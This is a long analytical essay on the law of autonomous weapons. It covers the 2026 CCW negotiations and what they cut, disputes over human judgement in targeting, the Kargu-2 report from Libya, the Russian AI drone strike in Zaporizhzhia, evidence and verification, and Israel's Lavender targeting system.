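Lawyers disagree about what it means for a human to assess the legal obligations. In *Target Selection by Machines* (Articles of War, 2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, distinguishes two readings. Under the first, a human must be answerable for the assessment but need not perform all of it. Under the second, a human must perform it and may never leave it to a machine. Sari thinks only the first reading is tenable.

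His argument starts from the duty to verify targets, which applies to the specific object under attack. Rocket launchers are military objectives, but someone or something must still establish that the object in front of the sensor is a launcher and not a civilian vehicle. When a weapon chooses its own target, nobody can check this at activation, because there is no particular object to check yet.

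Israel's Harpy, the drone that destroys radars, shows how humans and machines divide the task. People decide in advance that active enemy radars are lawful targets, compile a library of their signals, and set how close a match must be. The Harpy then circles, compares the signals it detects with the library, and dives on a match, or breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. Sari argues that no weapon of this kind could be lawful if humans had to make every legal determination themselves. The ICRC maintains that humans cannot delegate these determinations to machines, but it does not conclude that all such weapons are unlawful.

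The ICRC's answer is reasonable for some weapons. The law requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify a target, and an officer may be able to meet this requirement in advance by choosing the conditions carefully. If he knows that the only radars in a stretch of desert belong to enemy missile batteries, he can be confident that any radar the Harpy finds there will be a lawful target. He can be much less confident in a street, where the next person to match the profile may be a fighter, a civilian or a fighter who has just surrendered. The ICRC's view therefore permits some autonomous weapons, but mainly in the narrow conditions it already recommends.

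A drawback of Sari's reading is that, if a human need only be answerable, an officer could leave the whole assessment to software and sign for the result, as the operator does in Arkin's design when he types his name. Sari accepts that current systems cannot make the judgements that proportionality requires. One of his suggestions is to program a weapon to break off any attack that calls for a judgement it cannot make. He acknowledges that such a weapon would often be useless, since it would have to hold its fire whenever civilian property was at risk as well as people.

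### What the negotiators cut

On Thursday 3 September, with a day and a half left, in den Bosch circulated a revised draft without a paragraph that had been in the December version. Under that paragraph, states were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it belongs in treaties, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have. He therefore removed the paragraph and left the subject to possible future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal, and Armenia said it would have liked the text to address transfers.

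Many delegates thought the work was nearly finished. South Korea was ready to accept the draft as it stood. Switzerland called it "a possible landing zone" but warned that further deletions could endanger the whole package, and Brazil said that more dilution would be "untenable". The draft was then diluted further, but Switzerland and Brazil still joined the consensus.

According to Human Rights Watch, the final report dropped earlier drafts' references to ethical considerations, design, development, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also refers only to IHL, where earlier drafts referred to international law as a whole. Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States", but does not say which of them asked for which cut. Austria complained a week later that "a few delegations" had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute,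 but did not name them.

The four technical requirements were probably the greatest loss. A weapon is predictable if its users know beforehand how it will behave, and reliable if it behaves that way consistently. It is traceable if investigators can reconstruct which data and which people led to a strike, and explainable if somebody can give the reason for the strike in terms a human understands. A munition might perform perfectly in summer trials because it has learned to associate fighters with dust on their boots. Its users would have good test results but would not know that it will fail in the rain. They would have seen the problem if they had been given an explanation of how it recognises fighters.

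These requirements were not in the December draft but appeared in the June and July versions. The ICRC praised them in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) as giving practical effect to the ban on indiscriminate attacks. In September the chair acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the paragraph's vocabulary as agreed terms of IHL, and he tried to save it by explaining what each term required. He did not succeed, and all that remains of them in his later summary of the adopted text is a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of the weapons in different circumstances.

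The cut also hurts those who want to let machines do more. Sari had relied on the four requirements to set the limits of delegation. In his view, commanders may leave part of the verification to a weapon only if they can anticipate how the weapon will do it and account for it afterwards. The states removed the words less than two weeks after he published this on 25 August.

Existing law limits the damage from the cut. The July draft prohibited the use of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as IHL requires, and Human Rights Watch says that the final report retains restrictions on systems that cannot comply with IHL. An army still may not use a weapon without any idea of what it will do. But an army can more easily claim to understand a weapon's effects in general than show how the weapon reached a particular decision, so the cut makes it harder to hold anyone to account for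 an individual death.

The December draft's reference to ethics was brief, but apart from a version of the Martens Clause, it was the draft's only suggestion that a commander should consider anything besides the law. The final text omits this reference, and with it the suggestion that a commander should consider whether a lawful strike might still be wrong.

Removing design and development from the text shifts attention to the officer who uses the weapon, although an engineer may have made the fatal mistake years earlier when choosing the training images. The narrower reference to law is less surprising, because the CCW deals with armed conflict, but it means the text does little to address Türk's worry about police forces. The chair described it as a reference to "international law applicable in armed conflict", which many lawyers take to include human rights law as well as IHL.

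### Which weapons the text covers

States call their definition of an autonomous weapon a "characterisation", partly because they have reserved the right to change it. They argued for two years over whether the definition should require that a weapon can identify a target as well as select and engage it. They dropped "identify" in May 2025 and restored it that December. The June 2026 draft covered weapons combined with "functionally integrated technological components that can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by the human operating them.

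The final version uses the words "is capable of", which apply to everything that follows them in the paragraph. Before the text was adopted, In den Bosch formally recorded how the group understood those words. "What matters is what a system is capable of doing," he said. The purpose a system was designed for and its primary function do not matter, and the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on them. Without this understanding, a manufacturer could have avoided the rules by selling an attack drone as a scouting drone.

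The characterisation of LAWS also excludes a weapon if the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined the specific target or group of targets. The chair gave the example of a particular military formation that they have identified. The exclusion does not apply if they only choose a category, such as "tanks", and let the weapon find one. During the talks, one delegation objected to a proposal to add "the moment of engagement", which would have limited the exclusion to cases where humans had determined the time as well as the target. It argued that the question should be who determines the target.

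A manufacturer sells a hypothetical drone, Magpie, for reconnaissance. It normally sends pictures to an operator and waits for approval before attacking. If it loses its radio link, it can search for artillery and attack whatever matches a stored profile. The army that buys it promises never to use this mode. The text still covers Magpie because it is capable of choosing and attacking targets alone. By the same reasoning, the text presumably covers the American Patriot even when its crew uses the manual mode. The requirements on judgement and control then apply to both systems, but coverage does not prohibit either one.

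A crew using a hypothetical missile called Tern photographs six armoured vehicles in a quarry, loads the pictures and fires six missiles. In flight, the missiles divide the vehicles among themselves, and they can attack nothing else. If the vehicles have left, the missiles crash into empty ground. Although Tern makes some choices in flight, it falls outside the characterisation because people determined the whole group of targets. It would be covered if the crew could instead order it to destroy any armoured vehicle it found in the quarry.

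It is less clear whether the rules cover a missile that could work in both ways. Its capability suggests that they always do, but the exclusion depends on what people did before a particular attack. The chair said only that the sentences should be "read together and consistently", so a government could still argue that such a missile falls outside the rules.

The text does not cover purely advisory systems. Suppose software finds the same six vehicles in satellite images and ranks them, and a commander orders artillery to fire at them. The software has no weapon and cannot engage targets, and a person decides whether to attack after it makes its recommendation. The system would remain outside the text even if the commander approved all six in ten seconds without looking at the images. If engineers connected the software to the guns so that they fired unless somebody objected, the text would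 cover the combined system.

The boundary therefore depends on whether a person has to act before the weapon fires, not on how much thought they give it. People who approve passively, whom Blanchard and Bruun warned about, are left to a separate UN debate on military AI that only advises. The boundary also gives armies a reason to add an approval button to a weapon that hardly needs one, although under the chair's reading the button would count only if the weapon could not work without it.

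### The ICRC's two additions

The ICRC endorsed the July draft as a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations but wanted any treaty to include two more rules. One would prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile "otherwise represents one or more persons". The other would limit the targets of all other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", objects such as tanks, warships and military radars that are military regardless of their current use.

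The ICRC is concerned about how quickly a person's status can change. It is also concerned that armies whose weapons could not recognise surrender might break the rule against giving "no quarter", which forbids fighting in a way that leaves no survivors. Like Türk, it fears that such weapons would spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

The restriction to objects that are military by nature rests on similar reasoning. A civilian bus becomes a military objective while it carries troops, but it may be carrying schoolchildren an hour later, when a weapon programmed to attack it arrives. The apartment building with the mortar spotter on its top floor is also a military objective only because of how someone is using it, so under this rule a commander could attack it with an ordinary weapon but not with an autonomous one.

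Both additions are needed. A munition that searches for motorcycles would kill riders, but its profile does not formally represent a person. The ban on targeting people might therefore not cover it, but the restriction on objects would, because an ordinary motorcycle is not military by nature.

According to the ICRC, earlier drafts contained the restriction to military objectives by nature. The December draft had a looser version, which asked states to restrict the weapons to "military objects" and to a defined perimeter. The stricter wording was gone by July, and the ICRC says its removal "significantly undermine[s]" the text. The objection is fair, because IHL already allows attacks only on military objectives. Without either addition, most of the draft's prohibitions repeat existing IHL. A summary on the Articles of War site says that the final report, too, "does little more than reiterate"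 existing law, but that it has other value.

### What governments wanted

Austria and Brazil wanted a treaty and accepted a weak text to get one. Austria called the draft of 3 September "a minimum basis" for moving forward, and Brazil expected future work to settle the question of manufacture. The following week, at a meeting to prepare for the Review Conference, Austria asked for negotiations on a protocol, saying that "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It also warned that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law.

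The United States already has a national approach in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, whose special approval requirement Heyns had praised. The department updated the directive in January 2023, and Mako and Al-Thani still described that version as the basis of American policy in May 2026. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing and legal review. It neither prohibits autonomous weapons nor requires anyone to approve each attack.

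American diplomats insist that what counts as "appropriate" must vary with the weapon, the mission and the place. Mako and Al-Thani suggest that a system shooting down drones may need less human involvement at the time of use than a munition circling over a city. That is hard to dispute, and the term "context-appropriate" in the December draft allowed for the same variation.

The directive also resembles the Geneva measures in substance. It requires autonomous weapons to complete their attacks within a period and area that fit the commander's intentions, and otherwise to stop or request instructions. The United States therefore accepts such limits for its own forces, but it objects to letting other governments set them and to a duty of "control" that an opponent could accuse it of breaching. The disadvantage of a directive for everyone else is that the government that wrote it can decide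 what "appropriate" means and can rewrite the directive whenever it likes.

Russia repeated at the September preparatory meeting that existing law was enough. It argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that war does, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. Russia's position has shifted somewhat since 2019, when it objected to any mention of human control, but a duty to maintain such control would constrain states very little if each could decide what it required.

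Türkiye set out the most detailed reservations. It joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no legal obligations and that the word "must" refers only to duties that a state already has. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and it did not accept that the formulations in the text were settled customary law. It also said that the experts' work should not be a step towards a binding instrument, whereas Austria had agreed to the same text hoping that it would lead to one. Türkiye added that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share source code or training data.

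### Whether existing law is enough

The case against a new treaty is stronger than campaigners usually admit. IHL already applies to every weapon, including those not yet invented. Additional Protocol I requires its parties to review new weapons before using them, and the United States conducts such reviews under its own policy. On this view, an officer who releases an unpredictable munition over a market is already breaking the law, so a second law against it would add nothing.

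A new rule could also do harm. If a treaty fixed one level of human control for all weapons, it would probably be too strict for guns that stop missiles or too lax for weapons that target people. Sari adds that rules matched to today's division of work between people and machines will quickly become outdated, and that a "shallow, ill-considered definition" of human control would be worse than none. The United States also argues that fixed standards would put law-abiding armies at a disadvantage against enemies who ignore the standards.

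The best reply is that competent lawyers reach incompatible answers when they apply the existing rules to these weapons. The ICRC wants the commander to establish, when activating the weapon, that every strike will be lawful, which Sari thinks is impossible. Many uses of autonomous weapons in towns are illegal today if the ICRC is right, but some of them may be lawful if Sari is right, provided that the machine performs its part well enough. An agreed answer would help officers in the field and any judge who has to try them, and the general rules that both sides already accept have not produced one.

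National reviews cannot fill this gap alone, because states usually keep them secret and apply their own interpretations. States have also added specific rules to general ones before. IHL already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering when the CCW's parties banned blinding lasers, but the specific ban meant that states didn't have to argue about whether blinding a soldier causes unnecessary suffering.

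The argument about enemies who ignore the rules is partly right. A ban would restrain only the states that joined it, and inspectors would struggle to check compliance, since a software update could turn a drone that waits for approval into one that does not. But the same is true of much of IHL, which armies follow in part because they do not want to become like those who break it. The argument is strongest against limits that would make a defender lose battles, and weakest against the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people, if such weapons can rarely be used lawfully.

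Opponents of a treaty are therefore right that most of the agreed text repeats existing law, but that is partly because they or their allies removed most of the parts that would have added something, such as explainability. A treaty that only repeated IHL would still help a little by binding its parties to an agreed account of which weapons need special care. To settle the dispute between Sari and the ICRC, a treaty would have to specify what a human must do before activation and what a machine may do afterwards.

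### The Seventh Review Conference

Support for negotiations had grown quickly by the time the CCW's parties met in Geneva on 16 November 2026. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text (Varella 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*). A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that favoured negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots asked the conference for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol.

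NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, proposed starting negotiations on a legally binding agreement. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules. The Guardian reported that Russia had dragged out the talks, according to a summary by the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. The delegates argued through Friday night and finished early on Saturday 21 November.

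The states again compromised on a verb, agreeing to "develop" an instrument rather than "negotiate" one. Some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts have two years to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

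Thöni called the result a "significant achievement" because the CCW had agreed to start work on an instrument after more than ten years of discussion. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, used the same phrase and said the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open; it's not closed", according to A News. She was disappointed that procedural disputes had kept the conference from reviewing how states were implementing the rest of the convention.

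The ICRC regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and called the conference a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots described the mandate as "watered-down", and its director, Nicole van Rooijen, warned that armies were already using the technology on battlefields. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch said the agreement did not set out the steps needed to adopt new rules.

The optimists have a point about the mandate. Russia had told the preparatory meeting that the GGE should "remain a forum for discussions", but the experts now have to produce an instrument. Austria had asked for negotiations on a protocol and received less. Developing an instrument may differ little in practice from negotiating one, since diplomats will argue over the same sentences either way. The difference between a protocol and a political declaration is much larger. Any state can still block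 a protocol in 2028, and governments that want a treaty would then have to accept a weaker document or take the draft to the General Assembly.

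## The UN report of an autonomous drone attack in Libya

If a treaty ever requires human judgement in decisions to kill, somebody will have to find out whether armies exercise it. The most famous allegation that an autonomous weapon attacked people in a war, which takes up two sentences of a 548-page UN report on Libya, shows how difficult that is.

The Security Council banned arms deliveries to Libya in 2011, and a panel of independent experts reports violations to it. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) described how the UN-recognised Government of National Accord, supported by Türkiye, broke the siege of Tripoli in spring 2020. Forces under Khalifa Haftar, a commander from eastern Libya, had besieged the city. The panel wrote that unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems", such as the Kargu-2, and other loitering munitions had "hunted down and remotely engaged"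 Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. It added that the autonomous systems were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", which it called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it has a target, then flies into it and explodes. The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish state-owned company STM, is a four-rotor loitering munition small enough for one soldier to carry. According to STM (2026), the Kargu has a range of 10 kilometres and can stay in the air for more than half an hour.

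### What the panel did not establish

The panel did not establish that any Kargu-2 attacked in autonomous mode. The panel's first sentence names two kinds of aircraft joined by "or", so it would be true even if remotely piloted drones had carried out every attack. The second sentence describes how people had programmed the weapons rather than what the weapons did on a particular day. KPBS (2021) pointed out that the Kargu-2 also has a manual mode.

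Even the phrase "without requiring data connectivity" is ambiguous. Many missiles need no data link after launch because the person who fires them has already chosen the target. Only the word "find" suggests that the drone searched for a target itself.

The panel also did not report that an autonomous weapon killed anyone. The next paragraph of its report mentions "significant casualties", but this refers to losses among Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems. Zachary Kallenborn, one of the first writers to draw attention to the passage, wrote that "if anyone was killed in an autonomous attack", it would probably be the first known case, according to KPBS. Headlines such as Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* were less careful. UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the UN's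 disarmament research institute, opened by announcing the age of autonomous warfare, then qualified the claim with "Or so it would seem."

The panel's evidence is hard to assess. The panel based this part of the report on confidential military sources, information from the UN mission, published studies, its own analysis and social media. For the Kargu-2, it refers readers to a one-page infographic. According to its list of embargo violations, it identified the delivery of the drone on 27 May 2020, two months after the government's offensive began. The list also includes a Harpy, the munition that hunts radars, identified in April. If the "other loitering munitions" included the Harpy, the clearest case of an autonomous attack in Libya may have been an attack on a radar.

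Türkiye and STM denied the story. İsmail Demir, then head of the Turkish defence procurement agency, said that an autonomous attack could not have happened because his country's forces had an unambiguous procedure for the final order to attack, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, stressed the role of "a manual operator pressing a button", according to EurAsian Times. But an operator could press a button to launch a drone or to approve a target, and only approving a target would contradict the panel. The Turkish procedure is also weak evidence if Libyans operated the drones, and Live Science noted that it was unclear who had deployed them. Both men had a reason to deny the report, since the panel was accusing Türkiye of breaking an arms embargo.

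By May 2026, after twenty Kargus carrying anti-personnel warheads had attacked targets at a Turkish military exercise, Güleryüz was praising their "fully autonomous destruction of targets", a capability he had once denied. STM claims that drones in such a swarm can tell people from vehicles and attack whichever suits their warhead. The exercise does not show what the Kargu's software could do in Libya six years earlier, and it may not even show that the swarm chose its own targets. Defence Industry Europe's *STM conducts Türkiye's first live-ammunition swarm UAV test* describes an earlier test in which the drones split into groups assigned to three targets and attacked on a single command. Manufacturers call their drones "autonomous" when selling them but avoid the word when accused of a crime, so their brochures are poor evidence of whether the drones are autonomous.

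### Following a target and searching for one

IBTimes Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* explains that engineers train the recognition software in such drones on thousands of pictures from categories such as "military truck" or "person". In a typical design, the software examines each frame from the drone's camera, draws a box around anything that resembles a category, and gives the box a score. Whether a person or the software picks the target, the guidance software then steers the drone towards it in the same way, keeping its box in the middle of the picture until the drone hits.

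In Ukraine, a person usually picks the target. Russian jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its operator just before impact, so many Ukrainian drones have a function called "target lock". El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* describes the process, based on an interview that Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, gave to Business Insider. The operator sees a target on the video, selects it and marks it for the guidance system. If the signal then fails, the drone continues towards that target. Even without jamming, the Hornet, a strike drone that communicates through a Starlink terminal, can lose its satellite connection by diving steeply.

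A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers its last 300 metres in about 11 seconds. The operator cannot call off the attack during that time, even if a bus stops beside the truck he marked. The software may also lose the truck behind a wall and pick up a similar one on the other side. These dangers are real, but artillery shells cannot be recalled either, and the operator has looked at this particular truck and decided to destroy it. Target lock therefore leaves most of the human judgement in place. It leaves less as the time between the decision and the strike grows, because after ten minutes the truck may have a different driver and load.

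A drone that searches for its own target is given a category of target and an area, so nobody has looked at the truck it will hit. A rule against every attack that continues after the link fails would treat this drone the same as one whose operator had already chosen the target. It would take away Ukraine's main way of countering jamming and add very little human judgement.

Statements from the war in Ukraine often leave unclear whether a drone searched for its own target or finished an attack on one that an operator had marked. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, told *The New York Times* that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in "autonomous mode" as early as 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. That could mean either. He also said that Ukraine had recently tested a fully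 autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Zhluktenko says that every system now deployed keeps a person substantially involved, above all in choosing the target. Both may be right if the Crimean system is still only being tested.

### The drone at the petrol station

Investigators have much better evidence about a Russian drone that exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 than about the Libyan attack. The drone killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* and Tom's Hardware summarise the *New York Times* investigation that made the case known. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told the newspaper that these were the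 first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting.

Ukrainian investigators based that conclusion on three findings. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which emitted radio signals, and the drones they recovered had no antennas for remote control. The wreckage contained a Jetson Orin, a minicomputer from the American company Nvidia that sells for a few hundred dollars. The computers were unencrypted, so the investigators could read their contents, which included terrain images for navigation and code listing the kinds of object the drones were to attack. Earlier Russian drones had mostly used artificial intelligence to home in on a target at the end of the flight, with a person making the final decision, according to Головне в Україні's *NYT*, a Ukrainian summary of the same reporting.

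This evidence is far stronger than two sentences from confidential sources, although most of it comes from one side in the war. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were Jetson Orins, but it did not confirm the Ukrainian account of the code.

Even so, it is unclear how much the software decided. Russian operators sent the drone to that petrol station, and the software, trained to recognise propane tanks, picked the exact point to hit. Russia could argue that people had determined the specific target, which would place the drone outside the definition the Geneva experts drafted. Ukraine could answer that the operators chose only a place and left the machine to select what to destroy there.

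The three people died when the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit a wall and exploded near where they were sheltering below. The software's choice of a tank therefore also did not directly cause their deaths. A pilot watching a video might have steered round the building or seen the people. But the worst decision was probably a person's choice to send an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city. A petrol station is a civilian object unless its use makes it a military objective.

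### What wreckage and video can show

Some weapons leave better evidence of a human decision than others. In January 2020 an air strike on a military academy in Tripoli killed 30 cadets, by the UN panel's count. Libyan military engineers collected the fragments and identified a Chinese Blue Arrow 7, a laser-guided missile fired from a drone. A missile of this type normally follows a spot of laser light that somebody keeps on the target, so the fragments were evidence that a person had aimed it.

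Fragments of a Kargu-2 do not show whether an operator or the drone chose the target. The same camera and computer can follow a truck that an operator marked or search for one, and the difference may be a setting in a menu or a command sent by radio. In either case, video from the drone shows a truck getting larger. The explosion may destroy any record the drone kept, and the remaining records are on the operator's equipment, which belongs to the army under suspicion.

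| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and computer | The drone may have been able to recognise or follow objects | Whether it did so in this attack |
| No radio antenna | Nobody could approve or stop the attack in flight | Whether somebody fixed the exact target before launch |
| List of object types in the software | What the drone could search for | Whether the search function was on |
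| Video of the strike | What the drone flew towards | Who picked it |
| The operator's records | The mode, and when the operator gave each command | Whether the operator thought about it |

Compliance with Guterres's demand for human control and judgement is harder to verify than compliance with a ban on an object. The panel in Libya could establish that Kargu-2s had arrived in breach of the embargo, because people can photograph a drone. It had no similar way to establish what an operator knew or considered before an attack.

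Older weapons raise the same problem to some extent. Nobody outside an artillery battery can see whether its commander weighed the danger to civilians, so courts have to infer it from orders, testimony and results. But investigators of an artillery strike at least know that somebody chose the target and can try to question that person, whereas with a drone that may have searched for targets on its own, they must first find out whether anyone chose the target.

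### Logs, limits on targets and inquiries

Heyns suggested in 2013 that armies install recorders. A useful log would contain the drone's mode, the software version, the picture the operator saw, and the times at which the picture appeared and the operator approved the attack. It would show immediately whether the drone was locked onto a target or searching for one. It would also expose the worst approvals. An operator who approved 12 targets in 30 seconds spent an average of two and a half seconds on each and cannot have weighed much. An operator who took four minutes over one target may have studied it or may have been doing something else, so logs are better evidence that judgement was absent than that it was exercised.

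The army that keeps the log can also alter it. As a partial remedy, the army could give an outside body a "hash" after each mission. A hash is a short code calculated from the log, and it would no longer match if anyone changed the log later. The outside body would learn no secrets unless an inquiry opened the log. This would make it possible to detect whether an army had rewritten its records after a scandal, but not whether it had falsified them before handing over the hash or left a mission out. States that cut traceability from the Geneva text are unlikely to accept even this.

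Limits on target types are easier to check because they depend on how the software is programmed, not on what someone was thinking. If states adopted the ICRC's proposal to limit targets to objects that are military by nature, a drone that could not receive commands and was programmed to find propane tanks would be illegal whatever its operators intended, and the evidence from Zaporizhzhia would be strong evidence of a breach. The ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people would be easier to check for the same reason. STM's description of drones that distinguish people from vehicles and engage them would already justify some questions about compliance.

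But a list of object types can mislead, because a drone that needs approval for every attack might recognise people only to point them out to its operator. Investigators would also have to show that it could attack people without approval. The investigators in Zaporizhzhia were helped by the Russians' failure to encrypt their drones, which armies will probably learn to do.

A national inquiry could get past the encryption, because it can demand the passwords, the orders and the operators' testimony. It is the only one of these remedies that could establish what a person considered before an attack. But governments rarely want to find their own soldiers guilty, and an inquiry by the other side has no access to this evidence. After the strike on the military academy, Libyan engineers took about two months to report on the missile. On the first anniversary of the strike, the Libyan army's humanitarian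 committee announced that it had begun preliminary investigations aimed at prosecuting those responsible.

A treaty could put the burden of proof on the army, as Heyns wanted for the weapons themselves. A state that used a weapon capable of searching for targets would have to produce its records when a credible allegation arose, and refusing would itself be a breach. The Security Council had already imposed a similar duty by requiring states to cooperate with the UN Panel of Experts on Libya. Türkiye, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates gave no detailed answers to the panel's questions about arms deliveries. The panel found all three in repeated non-compliance but still did not get the answers.

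## Israel's Lavender system in Gaza

Yuval Abraham's *Lavender* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language sister publication Local Call, reported the accounts of six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had used software to choose people to bomb in Gaza after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. The UN panel in Libya had no such witness to describe what an operator considered before an attack. Because officers approved the attacks, the Lavender software is a decision-support system, and the text drafted in Geneva does not cover it. But the approval that these officers described involved hardly any judgement. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny much of their account.

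### How officers found people to bomb

The officers said that Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Engineers had trained it on data about known operatives to identify their common features, which it then looked for in everyone else.

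The IDF has not published the features Lavender uses. A 2021 book that Abraham attributes to the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence unit, gives examples for a similar machine, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that people who have fled their homes also move repeatedly and borrow phones.

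Officers set a threshold, and everyone who scored above it became a potential target. A senior officer, "B.", said the list reached 37,000 people at its peak but grew or shrank as the threshold moved. When officers ran short of targets, they attacked people with lower scores, and the software began to flag police officers and civil defence workers. Another source said that the training data had included civil defence workers. If so, the engineers had trained the software to treat some civilians' phone habits as signs that someone was a militant.

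Officers then entered names into tracking programs. One of these, "Where's Daddy?", alerted them when a marked person reached his family's home, but the bombing could come hours later. One source described a target who was at home at 8 p.m. but had moved elsewhere with his family by 3 a.m., when the air force bombed the building with two other families and their children inside.

The army used another system, Habsora ("the Gospel"), to propose buildings that militants were thought to use as targets. *A Mass Assassination Factory* (Abraham, 2023) had described it four months earlier. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the army used to find 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 in one day during the fighting of May 2021. That is 730 times the earlier rate, but it includes proposed targets that the army did not attack.

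### The 20-second check

About two weeks into the war, according to the sources, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked. They judged that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then allowed officers to adopt the software's lists without examining the intelligence behind them. Because the armed groups have no women in their military wings, the remaining check for a supposed junior operative was whether the target was a man, which an officer could tell from a voice on the phone.

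B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target and reviewed dozens a day. He told Abraham that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Before a strike, an officer also had to consider the expected civilian deaths, but did so on the assumption that the target had been correctly identified.

#### How many people the software misidentified

If the sample resembled the final list, a 10 per cent error rate would mean that about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly listed. If the sample contained 300 people, chance could put the true error rate between about 7 and 13 per cent, or between 2,400 and 5,000 people. Lowering the threshold after the test would probably have raised the rate, since it added people who looked less like known operatives. These figures count people on the list, and nobody has published how many of them the army attacked.

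The test measured affiliation with Hamas, which is looser than the legal standard. A member of a civilian part of Hamas may not be a lawful target. If the staff who checked the sample counted civil defence workers as Hamas, as the engineers did in the training data, the share of people who were not lawful targets was higher than 10 per cent.

Lavender could wrongly mark 3,700 people and still classify nearly every civilian correctly. If the other 33,300 people on the list were operatives, about 2.26 million people in Gaza were not, and the software wrongly marked roughly one in 600 of them. That error rate would be impressive in many other uses of such software, but when an army scores a whole population, even a tiny error rate produces thousands of wrong names. If a lower threshold for marking people had raised the rate to one in 300, there would have been about 7,500 wrong names.

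#### How long the checks took

Checking 37,000 people for 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours. One officer could do it in 26 eight-hour days, and ten officers in less than three. This assumes that B.'s pace was typical and that each person needed only one check.

B.'s workload suggests that spending only 20 seconds on each person was a choice. If "dozens" means 50 a day, his checks took about 17 minutes a day. He no doubt had other work, but 20 officers spending ten minutes on each person could have checked the entire list in about 39 working days. Ten minutes might be enough to notice that a man's phone had recently belonged to someone else.

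In earlier wars, officers cross-checked the evidence on each person, which was feasible because they targeted only a few dozen senior commanders. If each such investigation took one working day, 100 officers would have needed 370 working days to get through Lavender's list. The army could not have investigated every junior operative thoroughly within weeks, but it could have attacked fewer of them.

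#### What checking the target's sex could catch

The check could catch a mistake only if the person was a woman. If the 3,700 errors were split equally between the sexes, it would have caught 1,850 and left 1,850 men and boys on the list. Most of the examples the sources gave involved men, such as a man with the same name and nickname as an operative. B. said most mistakes happened because a target had given his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man". If only one error in ten concerned a woman, the check would have caught 370 and missed 3,330. Both calculations assume that staff measured the 10 per cent error rate before anyone checked for women, which the sources did not make clear.

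B. said that his orders did not require him to question the machine. "Automation bias" is therefore not quite the right name for what he described, because the term suggests that an officer trusts a machine too much when he is supposed to question it, which experiments can study. Better training would have made little difference to an officer with B.'s orders.

### What the Israeli military denies

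The IDF answered in a statement to *The Guardian*, which had received the officers' accounts before publication. Its answers to the main figures, together with a statement it gave to +972, were these:

| Claim | Who made it | The IDF's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked about 37,000 people | Four officers | It is "simply a database", and does not list confirmed operatives eligible for attack |
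| Officers took about 20 seconds and checked only the target's sex | B. gave the time, and several sources described the check | Analysts must independently verify that every target is lawful |
| About 10 per cent of the people marked were not militants | B. and other sources, from an internal check | It uses no AI system to identify terrorists |
| Up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths were allowed for each junior operative | One source for each number | Commanders weigh military advantage and civilian harm for each target |
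| The army killed junior operatives only with unguided bombs | Three officers | A clear majority of its munitions are precision-guided |

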